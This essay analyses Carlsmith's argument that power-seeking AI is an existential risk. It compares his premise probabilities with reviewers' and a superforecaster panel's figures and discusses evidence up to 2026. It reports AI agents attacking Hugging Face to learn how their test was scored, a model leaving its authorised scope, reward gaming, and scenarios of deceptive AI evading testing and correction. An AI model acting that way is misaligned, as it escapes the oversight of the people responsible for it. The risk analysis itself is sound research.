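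Aschenbrenner and Garfinkel also have long timelines, putting the Timelines premise at 25% and 30%, but other premises matter just as much for them. Aschenbrenner differs from Carlsmith only on Timelines, Disempowerment and Catastrophe. His total would rise from 0.5% to 1.4% if he used Carlsmith's number for Timelines, or to 2% if he instead used Carlsmith's numbers for Disempowerment and Catastrophe.

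Aschenbrenner said he disagreed most with those last two premises. He expected rival AI systems, governments and companies to keep a misaligned system in check, much as states and companies restrain one another today. He thought disaster would require either a sudden leap in capability or many systems deceiving people in the same way for years. If people did let an AI keep power, he thought its goals would probably be only slightly misaligned. His long timelines also affected the later premises, because he expected other very capable AI to come first and help with alignment.

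Garfinkel's low figure for Alignment Difficulty, 15%, lowers his total slightly more than his timelines do. He doubted the instrumental convergence hypothesis as Carlsmith stated it, and was wary of relying on the notion of an AI's "objectives". He thought selecting for systems that don't seek power might be easy in practice. If he had used Carlsmith's figures for both Timelines and Alignment Difficulty, his total would be about 2.3% instead of 0.4%.

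Anonymous 1 was far more pessimistic than Carlsmith on three premises, giving 90% for Timelines, 80% for Alignment Difficulty and 90% for Disempowerment. The total is only 2% because this reviewer gave High-Impact Failures 10%, expecting warning shots and corrective feedback to prevent damage on that scale. With Carlsmith's 65% for that premise, the total would be about 15%. Anonymous 1 thinks that if such damage did occur, people would have almost no chance of stopping the problem. The reviewer also rejected Carlsmith's comparison with climate change, since far more people can emit carbon than will be able to build an APS system.

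Thorstad put Timelines at 75%, higher than Carlsmith did, and agreed that permanent disempowerment would be a catastrophe. But he put Alignment Difficulty at 0.1% and Disempowerment at 0.5%. Replacing those two estimates with Carlsmith's would raise his total 32,000-fold, to 0.7%. He wanted a positive argument for instrumental convergence and was sceptical that any loss of power would be permanent.

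Anonymous 2 also thought that a trillion dollars of damage was likely and that it would almost never lead to disempowerment. This reviewer expected some of the warning shots to come from people misusing AI, and thought that Carlsmith had neglected the link between misuse and misalignment catastrophes.

### The reviewers' medians beside the panel's

The reviewers' medians in the next table come from arithmetic on the twelve rows above, and are not Carlsmith's own figures.

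| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Reviewers' median | Panel, isolated round | Panel, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 70% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment Difficulty | 40% | 57.5% | 50% | 58% |
| High-Impact Failures | 65% | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 50% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 85% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Overall | 5% | 2.75% | 0.3% | 1% |

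The reviewers and the panel gave almost the same estimate for Alignment Difficulty, and both thought it more likely than Carlsmith did. But the reviewers' median for High-Impact Failures is more than twice the panel's, and their median for Disempowerment is ten times the panel's final figure. The agreement on Alignment Difficulty makes it harder to attribute the panel's low total to ignorance of the alignment problem, since its members took the problem as seriously as people who had worked on it and still expected the world to contain the damage.

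In the isolated round, before the superforecasters talked to one another, the reviewers' median for Disempowerment was already almost four times the superforecasters' median, and the gap then widened.

No reviewer was as optimistic as the panel on both Disempowerment and High-Impact Failures. Only Thorstad and Anonymous 2 put Disempowerment at or below 5%. The next lowest figure was Aschenbrenner's 20%, although he was among the most optimistic reviewers overall. Only Anonymous 1 put High-Impact Failures at or below the panel's 25%, and that reviewer gave Disempowerment 90%.

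The medians leave out missing answers, so those for Alignment Difficulty and Catastrophe are based on ten reviewers, and those for Incentives, High-Impact Failures and Disempowerment on eleven. Soares is included only in the medians for Timelines and the overall figure. Answers such as "above 80%" don't need an exact value, because they all fall clearly on one side of the median.

Leaving Soares out of the other columns makes the reviewers look more moderate than they were. If his 95% counted towards Alignment Difficulty and he had 95% or more in each of the last three columns, the medians would rise to 65% for Alignment Difficulty, 72.5% for High-Impact Failures, 57% for Disempowerment and 90% for Catastrophe. Anonymous 2's uncertain answers matter less. Reading the Timelines answer as about 1% would lower that median from 70% to 65%, and dropping the doubtful Catastrophe answer would raise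 the Catastrophe median from 85% to 90%.

The reviewers' overall median, 2.75%, is much closer to the panel's than their premise figures would suggest. Multiplying their six premise medians gives about 9%. The two figures differ partly because reviewers with low totals were low on different premises. One or two very low answers on a premise have little effect on its median, but they greatly reduce those reviewers' own totals. Timelines also account for part of the difference. Dividing each reviewer's total by their figure for Timelines gives the risk if APS systems become feasible, and the median of those results is about 10%, slightly above Carlsmith's 7.9%.

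The groups differ most in their highest estimates. Five of the twelve reviewers put the total at 5% or more, compared with about a quarter of the panel in the isolated round. The panel's highest answer was 15%, while three reviewers gave 30% or more. No superforecaster's estimate was close to Soares's or Kokotajlo's.

### Carlsmith's estimate after 2021

In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note to his report saying that his overall estimate had risen above 10%. When the panel gave its first answers that September, his published estimate was already at least ten times the panel's eventual 1%. People who compare 5% with 1%, as Carlsmith himself did in 2023, are using an estimate he had already raised.

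The note said his probabilities had shifted but gave no new ones for the premises. Shorter timelines alone can't easily account for the change, because even certainty about Timelines would have raised the product only to 7.9%. He must also have raised his probability for at least one later premise, or given much more weight to catastrophes outside the six premises. Outsiders can't tell which, so premise-by-premise comparisons have to use his 2021 numbers.

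He then wrote a condensed version of the report. *Summary* (rileyharris, 2023), a blog post on which the writer asked Carlsmith for feedback, gives that version's estimate as a greater than 10% chance by 2070. Carlsmith announced in *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI (shorter version)* that the condensed version would appear in a collection from Oxford University Press. The collection, *Essays on Longtermism*, came out in September 2025, but the condensed version and its figure were already public two years earlier.

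The panel's answers lowered Carlsmith's estimate somewhat, as he explained in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, but he gave no new number. He next gave a public indication of his view in November 2025, when he left Open Philanthropy to help the AI company Anthropic decide how its model Claude should behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he put the chance that frontier AI destroys or disempowers humanity in double digits and described himself as substantially more worried about existential risk from misalignment than the median view at Anthropic. "Double digits" is consistent with his May 2022 note, but it is too broad to show whether he had become more or less worried since then. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, written after he joined Anthropic, he considers how the world might hold back AI capabilities,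 speaking for himself and not for the company.

### Reviewers who have returned to the subject

The reviewers' figures reflect their views when they wrote their reviews. Aschenbrenner warned that his were from about July 2021, and by 2024 he was arguing publicly that AGI could plausibly arrive by 2027. In 2021 he expected APS systems to come later than other very capable AI, so the two positions don't strictly contradict each other. Still, it is hard to see how he could now give APS systems only a 25% chance by 2070. Even with Carlsmith's 65% for Timelines, his 2021 estimates for the other premises would give an overall probability of only 1.4%, so a change on timelines alone would not put him among the pessimists.

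As a reviewer, Thorstad objected that the report lacked a positive argument for instrumental convergence. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he develops this objection by examining mathematical results meant to prove that artificial agents will tend to seek power. He argues that the leading theorems face five challenges and don't establish the kind of instrumental convergence that the argument for catastrophe needs.

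## Whether such systems will be built and will be hard to align

The panel was more pessimistic than Carlsmith about Timelines, Incentives and Alignment Difficulty. Together, these premises lead to a world with powerful AI agents that people find hard to make safe. Much has happened on all three since the panel's last update in spring 2023.

### Timelines

Carlsmith gave this premise 65%, his reviewers' median was 70%, and the panel's final median was 80%.

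Carlsmith defended his 65% figure only briefly and drew partly on other people's forecasts. Ajeya Cotra, a colleague at Open Philanthropy, had used the human brain as a guide to how much computing power it would take to train an AI that transforms the world, and then estimated when developers could afford it. Her model gave a probability above 65% that such an AI would exist by 2070. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median forecast for the first publicly known AGI was 2038. Depending on the wording, AI researchers surveyed in 2017 gave a chance of over 30% or over 50% that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2066, but only 3% or 10% that machines would have automated all labour by then. These are nearly the same event, and Carlsmith advised readers not to give the numbers much weight. He could imagine going somewhat below 65%, but thought anything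 under 10% "weirdly confident". Wallace gave 10%, and two superforecasters gave 9% and 5% when working alone.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament on existential risks with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) summarises the reasons teams gave for expecting advanced AI sooner or later. Those who expected it sooner pointed to recent progress and to scaling laws, the regular improvement that comes from adding computing power and data. They also thought a war could set off an arms race. Those who expected it later replied that scaling laws might stop holding, so that progress would need new breakthroughs, and that the others were giving too much weight to the last few years. Some teams also noted that people who had thought about the question for a long time tended to have shorter timelines.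 This is weak evidence, because people who expect AI soon have more reason to study it.

### Why the panel gave APS systems 80% and AGI 40%

The panel thought APS systems were twice as likely as AGI by 2070. The next table compares the definitions, including the one from the 2026 survey. Good Judgment's AGI question closely followed Beckstead's.

| | APS system (Carlsmith) | AGI (Beckstead) | AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) |
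|---|---|---|---|
| Range of work | Some set of tasks that bring real power | Any job | Every mainly non-physical occupation |
| Standard | Better than the best humans | As good as a human who can do the job | Better than a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks |
| Cost | Financially feasible to build | $25 an hour or less | At most five times the cost of human labour |
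| Planning and strategic awareness | Required | No explicit requirement | No explicit requirement |
| What has to happen by the date | People could build it | It exists | Most of the survey's panellists agree that it exists |

APS systems have to meet a higher standard than AGI on the tasks they do, but AGI is harder to achieve overall. An AI that hacks better than any human and plans strategically would be an APS system even if it could not teach a class or fix a boiler. The Timelines premise could also be true without anyone building APS systems, perhaps because governments had banned them.

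The gap is harder to defend if the APS system excels at scientific research. Beckstead thought that AI able to automate science and technology would probably count as AGI, even if people still did some of the jobs. If so, most of the gap has to come from worlds where APS systems are good at something like hacking or persuasion but can't automate research, or where people could build them but don't. Such worlds would have to make up half of all those where APS systems are feasible. That seems too many, because if an AI beat the best humans in one of these fields in 2045, there would be another 25 years for AI to do the same in the others.

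The forecasts of superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had a similar gap. Their median date for "advanced AI" was 2060. To qualify, a system had to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions competently in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn an old Atari game quickly. But in a follow-up survey, superforecasters gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, on almost the same definition as Beckstead's. They evidently expected AI to pass difficult tests long before it replaced workers, so the Good Judgment panel's gap probably reflects a real belief too.

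The follow-up also shows how unreliable such answers are. Its 13% is a third of the 40% that Good Judgment's superforecasters gave a few months later. In the same survey, the superforecasters' median probability of a year with more than 15% world economic growth was 3.8% by 2070 but 3% by 2100, although the later deadline can only make such a year more likely. Hadshar called the forecasters' views apparently inconsistent. The definitions therefore justify a large gap between APS systems and AGI, but probably not one of 40 points.

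The panel's low figures for Disempowerment make more sense if half of the worlds it had in mind contain only the weaker kind of APS system. If Carlsmith had wanted a precise threshold, he would have preferred machines that do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers. He may have pictured something closer to AGI than the panel did, in which case his 65% and the panel's 80% differ partly because they were forecasting different things.

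### Timelines in 2026

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, experts and superforecasters both gave a median 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it by 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying the 75% by the 80% gives about a 60% chance of AGI by 2065. The same calculation with the superforecasters' median year of 2047 gives roughly a 40% chance by then. Good Judgment's panel gave that probability for 2070, though different people and definitions could account for some of the difference.

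The institute also asked how AI would rank among history's technologies by 2040. On average, superforecasters gave a 23% chance that it would compare with agriculture and an 8.5% chance that it would compare with the rise of humans. Their forecasts had risen since the summer of 2025, while the general public's had barely changed.

Forecasts of AGI depend heavily on how the forecaster defines it. In March 2026, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI had already arrived. He was using Fridman's test, which an AI passes by building a company worth $1 billion, and added that the company needn't stay that valuable. Fortune (2026) reported that few AI researchers accept this definition and that they don't agree on a better one. The APS definition is also vague in places, but existing systems can be checked for each of its properties.

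Current systems clearly meet the planning condition. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures the longest software task a model can complete with a given reliability, where length is the time a skilled human would need. In May 2026, METR found that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos completed tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes with 80% reliability, as the Forecasting Research Institute noted. Three weeks earlier, the record had been an hour and a half. Tasks that long require a model to set intermediate goals and change course when something fails.

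Some systems also arguably have advanced capability. Carlsmith's list of skills that bring power includes persuasion and hacking. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and almost three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. In September 2026, OpenAI rated its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, "Critical", the top level on its own scale of cyber risk. But Carlsmith also required a system to automate the task almost fully, and winning arguments is only part of running a political campaign.

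Strategic awareness is the most doubtful of the three. Any leading chatbot can now sensibly discuss what would happen if it gained computing power or resisted being turned off. To qualify, it must also use that knowledge in its own plans, which is much harder to establish from outside. One hint comes from METR, which investigated the July 2026 break-in at the AI company Hugging Face and concluded that OpenAI's agents had attacked mainly to find out how their test was scored.

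On a lenient reading, Timelines may already be true or nearly true, and 80% by 2070 looks low. But a forecaster who raises that estimate to 100% also has to reconsider the estimates for the later premises. If the systems of 2026 count, those premises have to cover them too, and these systems are less able to overpower humanity than the ones Carlsmith worried about most.

### Incentives

Carlsmith and the median reviewer both gave this premise 80%, and the panel's final median was 90%.

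Carlsmith's main reason was that planning is useful. Selling a product or running an experiment means choosing actions by their likely results, often with little room for trial and error. A system that can't do this can do only part of the work. Planning may help even an AI that only answers questions, because it has to decide which data to look at and which lines of reasoning to follow. Companies could keep humans in charge of planning, but people are slow and hold the software back more as it gets faster. Carlsmith quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who pointed out that people who ask for directions really want to be at their destination.

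The most efficient way of building AI may also produce systems that plan, even when the task doesn't require it. A developer who lacks data for thousands of jobs may do better to train one general system and adapt it to each. A system trained on a large part of the internet will learn a lot about computers, companies and its own position. Carlsmith's last reason was that planning might appear in a system trained hard enough on something else, such as predicting text, without its designers noticing.

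Carlsmith was fairly cautious about claiming that AI would need to plan strategically or understand its surroundings. Translating a document or classifying a protein doesn't seem to require strategic planning. Squirrels bury nuts for the winter without much of a plan, and in 2021 self-driving cars operated with very little understanding of their surroundings. He thought people had a poor record when they argued that AI would need some ability because humans use it for the same task. He would have been substantially reassured by evidence that APS systems weren't uniquely useful.

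Thorstad gave the premise 20%. He wanted a clearer account of what counts as agentic planning and how much of the world a system must model to be strategically aware. His answer makes sense if the bar is high, because a firm can benefit greatly from software that books travel or fixes bugs without any picture of who holds power over it. Carlsmith's summary of Nanda's objections includes no reason for Nanda's 50%, so that doubt is hard to weigh. Both anonymous reviewers also gave 50%. One thought demand for machine learning might slow, and the other was uneasy about the definition of an APS system. Vague wording may have lowered these figures as much as any view about what businesses want. The superforecasters' answers in the isolated round ranged from 20% to 100%.

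Garfinkel gave the Incentives premise 80% but pressed Carlsmith on what "planning" means. He suggested that one sign of planning was whether a system could use extra time to think within a turn to keep improving its decision. Many AI systems in 2021 couldn't do this, but the "reasoning" models that OpenAI and its rivals have sold since 2024 can, and customers pay for the extra thinking time.

Companies now sell agents as a main product. According to an article in Lawfare, businesses are trying to build AI that acts in more autonomous, goal-directed ways because it might be useful and profitable. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect of AI on their earnings stayed at 37%. Firms therefore want agents before most of them can show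 a profit from AI, which could reflect either an economic incentive in its early stages or a fashion. AI companies have a stronger motive, because agents help them build the next model. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude was leading 26% of the company's AI research and development work, compared with under 1% in February. Claude did this work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these percentages.

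Carlsmith listed the danger of agents among the reasons developers might prefer other kinds of AI. A small test of this came in September 2026, when OpenAI paused training, evaluation and use of its most capable models with tools after an incident with an agent in training. It did not switch to a safer kind of product, and said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards. This fits the premise better than it fits Thorstad's 20% estimate. Only a much longer pause, or one by the whole industry, would suggest that fear of agents outweighs demand for them.

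### Alignment Difficulty

Carlsmith gave this premise 40%, his reviewers' median was 57.5%, and the panel's final median was 58%.

The premise concerns how much harder one engineering job is than another. Suppose one company is trying to build an AI that can run a supply chain and won't seek power on any input it will receive in use, while its rival needs only one that can do the same work and looks fine in demonstrations. If the careful company needs an extra month, it can probably accept the delay, but if it needs an extra ten years, the rival will have taken its customers. Carlsmith did not say where "much harder" begins, so two people could agree on the likely delay and still give different probabilities.

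Developers have a reason to close the gap, since AI that ignores its instructions is a bad product. The Alignment Newsletter, in a summary of Carlsmith's report, therefore raised the question of why anyone should expect them to fail. One reason is that developers don't write a system's goals directly. They reward behaviour, and the rewards may not match what they want. In her review of the evidence, Hadshar describes an agent that OpenAI trained to play a boat-racing game. It got points for hitting targets along the course, so it drove in circles, crashing and catching fire, and scored more than it would have by finishing. She calls this *specification gaming*. Even when the rewards are right, a system can learn the wrong goal if that goal leads to the same behaviour as the intended one in training but different behaviour afterwards. This is *goal misgeneralisation*. The Lawfare article gives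 a comparison from Soares and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who note that humans crave ice cream although evolution selected for healthy bodies.

Engineers routinely fix faulty reward functions, but Carlsmith argued that powerful AI would be unusually hard to fix, for three reasons that don't apply to ordinary engineering such as bridge building. People don't understand well how trained systems reach their decisions. A system that wants power has a reason to behave well during tests, so it may be working against its designers. And some mistakes could be impossible to undo.

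In 2023, Hadshar found strong evidence of specification gaming, including in systems already in use, but few examples of goal misgeneralisation and no public case of misaligned power-seeking. Some early experiments suggested that specification gaming might get worse as systems improved, because more capable agents given faulty goals strayed further from what their designers intended, sometimes suddenly. Hadshar also interviewed six AI researchers who work on existential risk, and most of them still regarded the evidence for misaligned power-seeking as at least somewhat speculative.

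Garfinkel gave 15% because he doubted that this evidence generalises. He was sceptical of the comparison with human evolution, since nobody selected humans for obedience, whereas developers can watch for power-seeking and select against it. He also wanted Carlsmith to consider more carefully the case where a company builds a planner out of many narrow modules, where people can test each module separately and check what passes between them.

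Wallace, who gave the premise 30%, thought that building APS systems and understanding their goals would go together, and doubted that people would teach goals by anything as crude as training data. Anonymous 1 also thought that better control of an AI's decisions might be needed to make it more capable, but still gave the premise 80%, so the idea is compatible with a high probability. The idea is also less plausible now, because companies sell capable agents whose behaviour they still shape largely through training examples and feedback.

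Thorstad's 0.1% estimate rests on his doubts about instrumental convergence. If faulty goals don't lead to power-seeking, safe systems are no harder to build than any other. A typical theorem of the kind Thorstad later criticised shows that, for most of the goals an agent could have, the best strategy keeps its options open. But developers don't pick a system's goals at random from all possible goals, so the theorem tells us little about the systems they will train. This is a good reason to doubt that power-seeking is inevitable, but a poor one for an estimate as low as 0.1%, because power-seeking could be common even if no theorem proves it.

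Kokotajlo and Lifland both gave 75%. Kokotajlo thought alignment itself was likely to be difficult. Lifland worried about the number of developers and wanted readers to ask how humanity would reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely. On that view, a safe method also has to be cheap and reliable enough for every developer to use, including careless ones.

The most direct recent evidence is OpenAI's decision in late September 2026 to shelve the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Reuters (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Carlsmith had expected ordinary testing to expose many problems before release, as it did here. The model stopped being attractive to deploy once OpenAI saw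 the results, as the premise's critics would predict.

The same decision also supports the pessimists. OpenAI has a lot of money and expertise and a strong commercial motive to make its agents obey, but it could not make this one dependable in time. Its tests can only catch failures that the model shows during testing. Lifland's argument also still holds, because another developer with the same results might have released the system. Carlsmith's definition covers that case, since it treats power-seeking as unintended even if the designers thought it likely and released the system anyway.

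It is unclear whether the model left its authorised scope because its objective was faulty or because it misunderstood its instructions, and only the first is misalignment in Carlsmith's sense. The length of the delay matters even more, and it was still unknown in early October, less than two weeks after the decision. If OpenAI fixes the model within a few weeks, the safe version was only a little harder to build, but a delay of years would be strong evidence for the premise.

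### The three premises together

The panel's medians for the three premises multiply to about a 42% chance that all three hold (0.80 × 0.90 × 0.58), about twice Carlsmith's 21% (0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40). The reviewers' medians multiply to 32%. Alignment Difficulty accounts for the largest part of the difference between the panel and Carlsmith. The panel's median for that premise is 1.45 times Carlsmith's estimate, compared with 1.23 times for Timelines and 1.13 times for Incentives.

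If Timelines and Incentives were both certain, the products would rise to 58% for the panel and 40% for Carlsmith, which are their figures for Alignment Difficulty. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 has moved the first two premises toward certainty but has done much less to settle Alignment Difficulty.

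## Whether failures would grow into a permanent loss of control

The panel thought it about twice as likely as Carlsmith did that people would be able to build APS systems, have strong reasons to, and find safe ones much harder to make. Its overall probability estimate is lower because it expected people to contain any failures that followed. Carlsmith's figures for High-Impact Failures and Disempowerment multiply to 26%, while the panel's final medians for the same two premises multiply to 1.25%.

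| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Panel, spring 2023 | Carlsmith's figure divided by the panel's | Share of the gap, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 80% | 0.81 | −6% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% | 0.89 | −4% |
| Alignment Difficulty | 40% | 58% | 0.69 | −12% |
| High-Impact Failures | 65% | 25% | 2.6 | 30% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 8 | 65% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 2.4 | 27% |
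| Product of all six | 5.1% | 0.2% | 25 | 100% |

The probabilities in the chain multiply, so each premise's share of the gap is calculated with logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition, rather than by subtracting one percentage from another. The natural logarithm is 2.08 for the eightfold gap on Disempowerment and 3.20 for the whole gap, which is 24.6-fold before rounding. Disempowerment therefore accounts for 65% of the gap, more than High-Impact Failures and Catastrophe together. The premises with negative shares are those on which the panel was more pessimistic than Carlsmith. If the two had agreed on those, the gap would be about 49-fold.

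In the isolated round, the gap between the products was much smaller, just under sixfold, but Disempowerment still accounted for 62% of it. The team discussion and the newcomers therefore changed the size of the disagreement much more than which premises it came from. This breakdown applies only to the premise figures, because the panel's overall answer of 1% is about five times the product of its medians.

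### Why a hard problem might not produce a disaster

The High-Impact Failures premise requires a trillion dollars of damage, about 1% of what the world produced in 2021. Only damage from misaligned power-seeking counts, so fraud committed by criminals using software that follows their instructions does not.

Someone can expect safe systems to be much harder to build than unsafe ones and still give this premise 25%, because people can respond to a hard engineering problem by not using the product. Carlsmith himself points out that if nobody could build planes that reliably stayed in the air, there would be few crashes, because people would stop flying. A household robot that killed cats would not sell. Failures are also expensive for the company responsible. He cites about $20 billion in direct costs from the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and tens of billions more in cancelled orders.

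On this view, developers catch most misbehaviour in testing, customers catch some of the rest, and losses stay well below a trillion dollars. Anonymous 1 held a similar view, giving Alignment Difficulty 80% and High-Impact Failures only 10%. Aschenbrenner also expected developers to solve the everyday alignment problems, since an AI that doesn't do roughly what its users want is useless. He thought Carlsmith should have focused on the failures that commercial pressure wouldn't prevent, above all deception.

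Carlsmith agreed that companies won't knowingly release an obviously useless system, but he worried about systems that are useful and behave well in every test. He asked readers to imagine that scientists breed chimpanzees much cleverer than humans and give them food and entertainment in exchange for designing vaccines and business strategies. The chimpanzees cooperate in the laboratory, but they don't care about humans and would take power if that got them more food. Politicians who refused their help would lose elections to those who accepted it, and companies that refused it would lose customers. Eventually some of the chimpanzees would be in a position to take more than they were given.

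Testing might fail in the same way with AI for several reasons. Developers can't try every situation a system will meet, especially if the world is changing quickly. A strategically aware system might work out what the testers want to see. Each developer also bears only part of the harm from a failure, and the more developers there are, the more likely one of them is to be careless. Carlsmith did not treat any of this as settled. He noted that drug companies also race one another to market, but regulation and legal liability have kept that race from ruining safety.

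The panel's lowest and highest answers, 0.001% and 100%, are both hard to defend. The low one means a 1 in 100,000 chance over nearly five decades, and the high one rules out any chance that companies decide against releasing such systems. Of the 21 forecasters, seven gave 7% or less, eight gave between 15% and 40%, and six gave 50% or more. The isolated median of 30% is close to many forecasters' answers, unlike the median for Catastrophe, where the panel split into two groups.

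Superforecasters think AI will probably do serious harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of May and June 2026, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62%, and the median member of the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Neither requires an AI that seeks power, and fifty deaths is a far lower threshold than a trillion dollars, so these answers are compatible with the panel's 25%. They imply that governments will probably see a serious AI accident long before 2070, though it may not teach them anything about misaligned power-seeking.

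### Correction before or after the damage

Two people who are equally confident that humans can stop misaligned AI might give very different answers to High-Impact Failures and Disempowerment if they expect humans to stop it at different points. Anonymous 1 gave High-Impact Failures 10% and Disempowerment 90%, while Non-expert #3 on the panel gave them 60% and 1%.

Multiplying each person's two answers removes this difference and gives the chance that, if the first three premises hold, misaligned AI does a trillion dollars of damage and then permanently disempowers humanity. This chance is 9% for Anonymous 1 and 0.6% for Non-expert #3.

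| Group | Median of each person's combined figure |
|---|---|
| Twelve reviewers | 30% |
| Carlsmith alone | 26% |
| Panel's 11 generalists, isolated round | 5% |
| Panel's 10 AI experts, isolated round | 0.7% |
| Whole panel, isolated round | 1.6% |

The reviewers' figure counts Soares's estimate as at least 95%, since that was his answer for the last three premises together. Without him, the figure is 20%.

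In the isolated round, the panel's highest combined estimate was 21%, below Carlsmith's 26%. The panel was divided, with ten of the 21 forecasters between 5% and 21% and the other eleven at 1.6% or below. Moving one forecaster from the lower group to the upper would have raised the median to 5%. On this panel, the generalists were closer to Carlsmith than the AI experts were, so knowledge of AI was not associated with greater concern about losing control.

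### The case that people would regain control

Carlsmith uses *correction* to mean that people notice an AI system seeking power in unintended ways and stop it from getting that power. Correction might be easy, for example if a laboratory caught a system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet and shut it down. It would be much harder if the system had already copied itself onto an unknown number of computers.

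Aschenbrenner argued in detail that correction would usually work, and Carlsmith answered each point in the same document. Aschenbrenner expected rivals to keep a misaligned AI in check, as they do powerful states and companies today. His main example was China, with 1.4 billion people and the second-largest military, and he also mentioned Amazon.

Carlsmith replied that AI systems could keep one another in check without keeping humans in power. He imagined a world run by many powerful systems, each trying to get clicks for a different website. None of them dominates the others, but no human institution can compete with any of them. Competition would protect people only if they had either aligned AI as capable as the misaligned kind or some other lasting advantage. He thought aligned AI would be a great help if people could build it, but other advantages, such as better security, seemed to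 him a temporary fix as long as AI kept improving.

This is a good reply to the comparison with China and Amazon. Both depend on people, who can refuse to work, leave or inform on their employers, and an AI that could automate the work would need far less human cooperation. Carlsmith also thought it plausible, though not necessary to his argument, that a single system or group could turn a lead into control of everything. He accepted that anyone who argues this has to explain why no human institution has ever taken over the world. He answered that technology might change much faster, and give its owner much more power, than it has in the past.

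Aschenbrenner thought a misaligned system would gain control of infrastructure and weapons mainly by hacking, and he expected specialised AI to be good at preventing hacks. Carlsmith agreed that this would help, but pointed out that attackers might have the advantage in cybersecurity, and that a system could also gain power by persuading, paying or threatening people.

Aschenbrenner thought computing power was an especially good thing to control because governments can use physical force on it. They could have the navy stop shipments of chips, or destroy a data centre with missiles. Carlsmith pointed out that training an AI takes much more computing power than running it, so a finished system might be dangerous with only a small part of the world's supply. It could buy or steal more, or operate under the protection of a company or government that was benefiting from it. Controlling chips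 therefore works best against a lone system that everyone recognises as hostile, and is much less useful against a misaligned system that is making money for someone.

The last defence is to tell one AI system to fight another, which Aschenbrenner thought would be fairly easy. He also found it implausible that systems built by rival countries would all fail in the same way and then cooperate. Carlsmith answered that they could easily share a flaw without cooperating, because if nobody knew how to align such systems, every developer would be building misaligned ones. He added that people who can't control an AI in general can't rely on it to fight on command. He did expect complicated bargaining between humans and various misaligned systems, rather than a single bloc of AI against humanity, and found some comfort in that.

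Aschenbrenner also thought societies were too cautious about new technology. He noted that regulators had suspended a Covid vaccine over very rare side effects, and that no country had deliberately infected volunteers in 2020 to test vaccines faster, although doing so could have brought a large advantage. Carlsmith offered research that makes viruses more dangerous as an example of too little caution.

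People might also start with a military advantage, an example of the strengths other than intelligence that Levinstein wanted Carlsmith to consider. Some forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey also expected warning events to lead to protective rules before AI could cause a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity.

These arguments make a reasonable case for a figure below Carlsmith's 40%, but a weaker one for 5%. Aschenbrenner himself gave Disempowerment 20%. He agreed with Carlsmith's 65% for High-Impact Failures, and said his own arguments did not make damage on the scale of climate change less likely. Multiplying his two estimates gives 13%, about ten times the panel's combined figure.

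Some of the panel's confidence may come from the wording instead. The premise requires AI to disempower nearly everyone, permanently, by 2070. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a project from spring 2023 in which eleven people sceptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, discussed it with eleven who were worried. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would have severe negative effects on humanity over the next thousand years was 30%, against 40% for the worried group. These effects include extinction and major falls in population or well-being, so they cover much more than disempowerment. Even so, sceptics who gave 30% may well think AI could end human control but doubt that it would happen within fifty years.

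### The case that they would not

The argument that people would correct failures depends largely on warning shots. Weaker systems are easier to stop and more likely to misbehave where people can see them, so serious misalignment should show up early. Garfinkel argued in 2020 that if progress is gradual, people should notice a real problem well before it becomes catastrophic, and that they presumably won't keep building systems that fail in frightening ways.

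Soares expected few useful warnings, because only systems within a narrow band of capability would be strong enough to alarm people and still weak enough to stop. Aschenbrenner imagined a frightening incident leading to a moratorium while less dangerous AI worked on alignment. Carlsmith similarly told him that the incident would have to be bad enough to make governments jointly shut down a profitable industry, yet people would still have to be able to stop the system responsible.

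The speed of progress affects how much this matters. If AI takes ten years to cross the band, there will be many chances to learn from systems inside it, but if it takes a few months there may be none. Carlsmith says Soares's pessimism may also reflect a belief that progress could come in sudden jumps, and that whoever gets ahead could easily turn the lead into control of everything. Carlsmith assumed neither, and thought the danger could be serious even if AI improved steadily and no system or country was far ahead.

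Carlsmith's own doubts are about how people would respond to a warning. They might fix the behaviour without fixing its cause. If developers punish a system for lying, for example, it may learn to avoid only the lies they can detect. More capable systems may also be better at knowing when people would catch them, so visible incidents could become rarer while the problem got worse, and developers might mistake that for success. Some developers could also understand the danger and carry on anyway, for profit or out of fear of their rivals. He compares this to climate change. A scientist first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments were discussing it at a high level by the late 1960s, and emissions were still rising when Carlsmith wrote.

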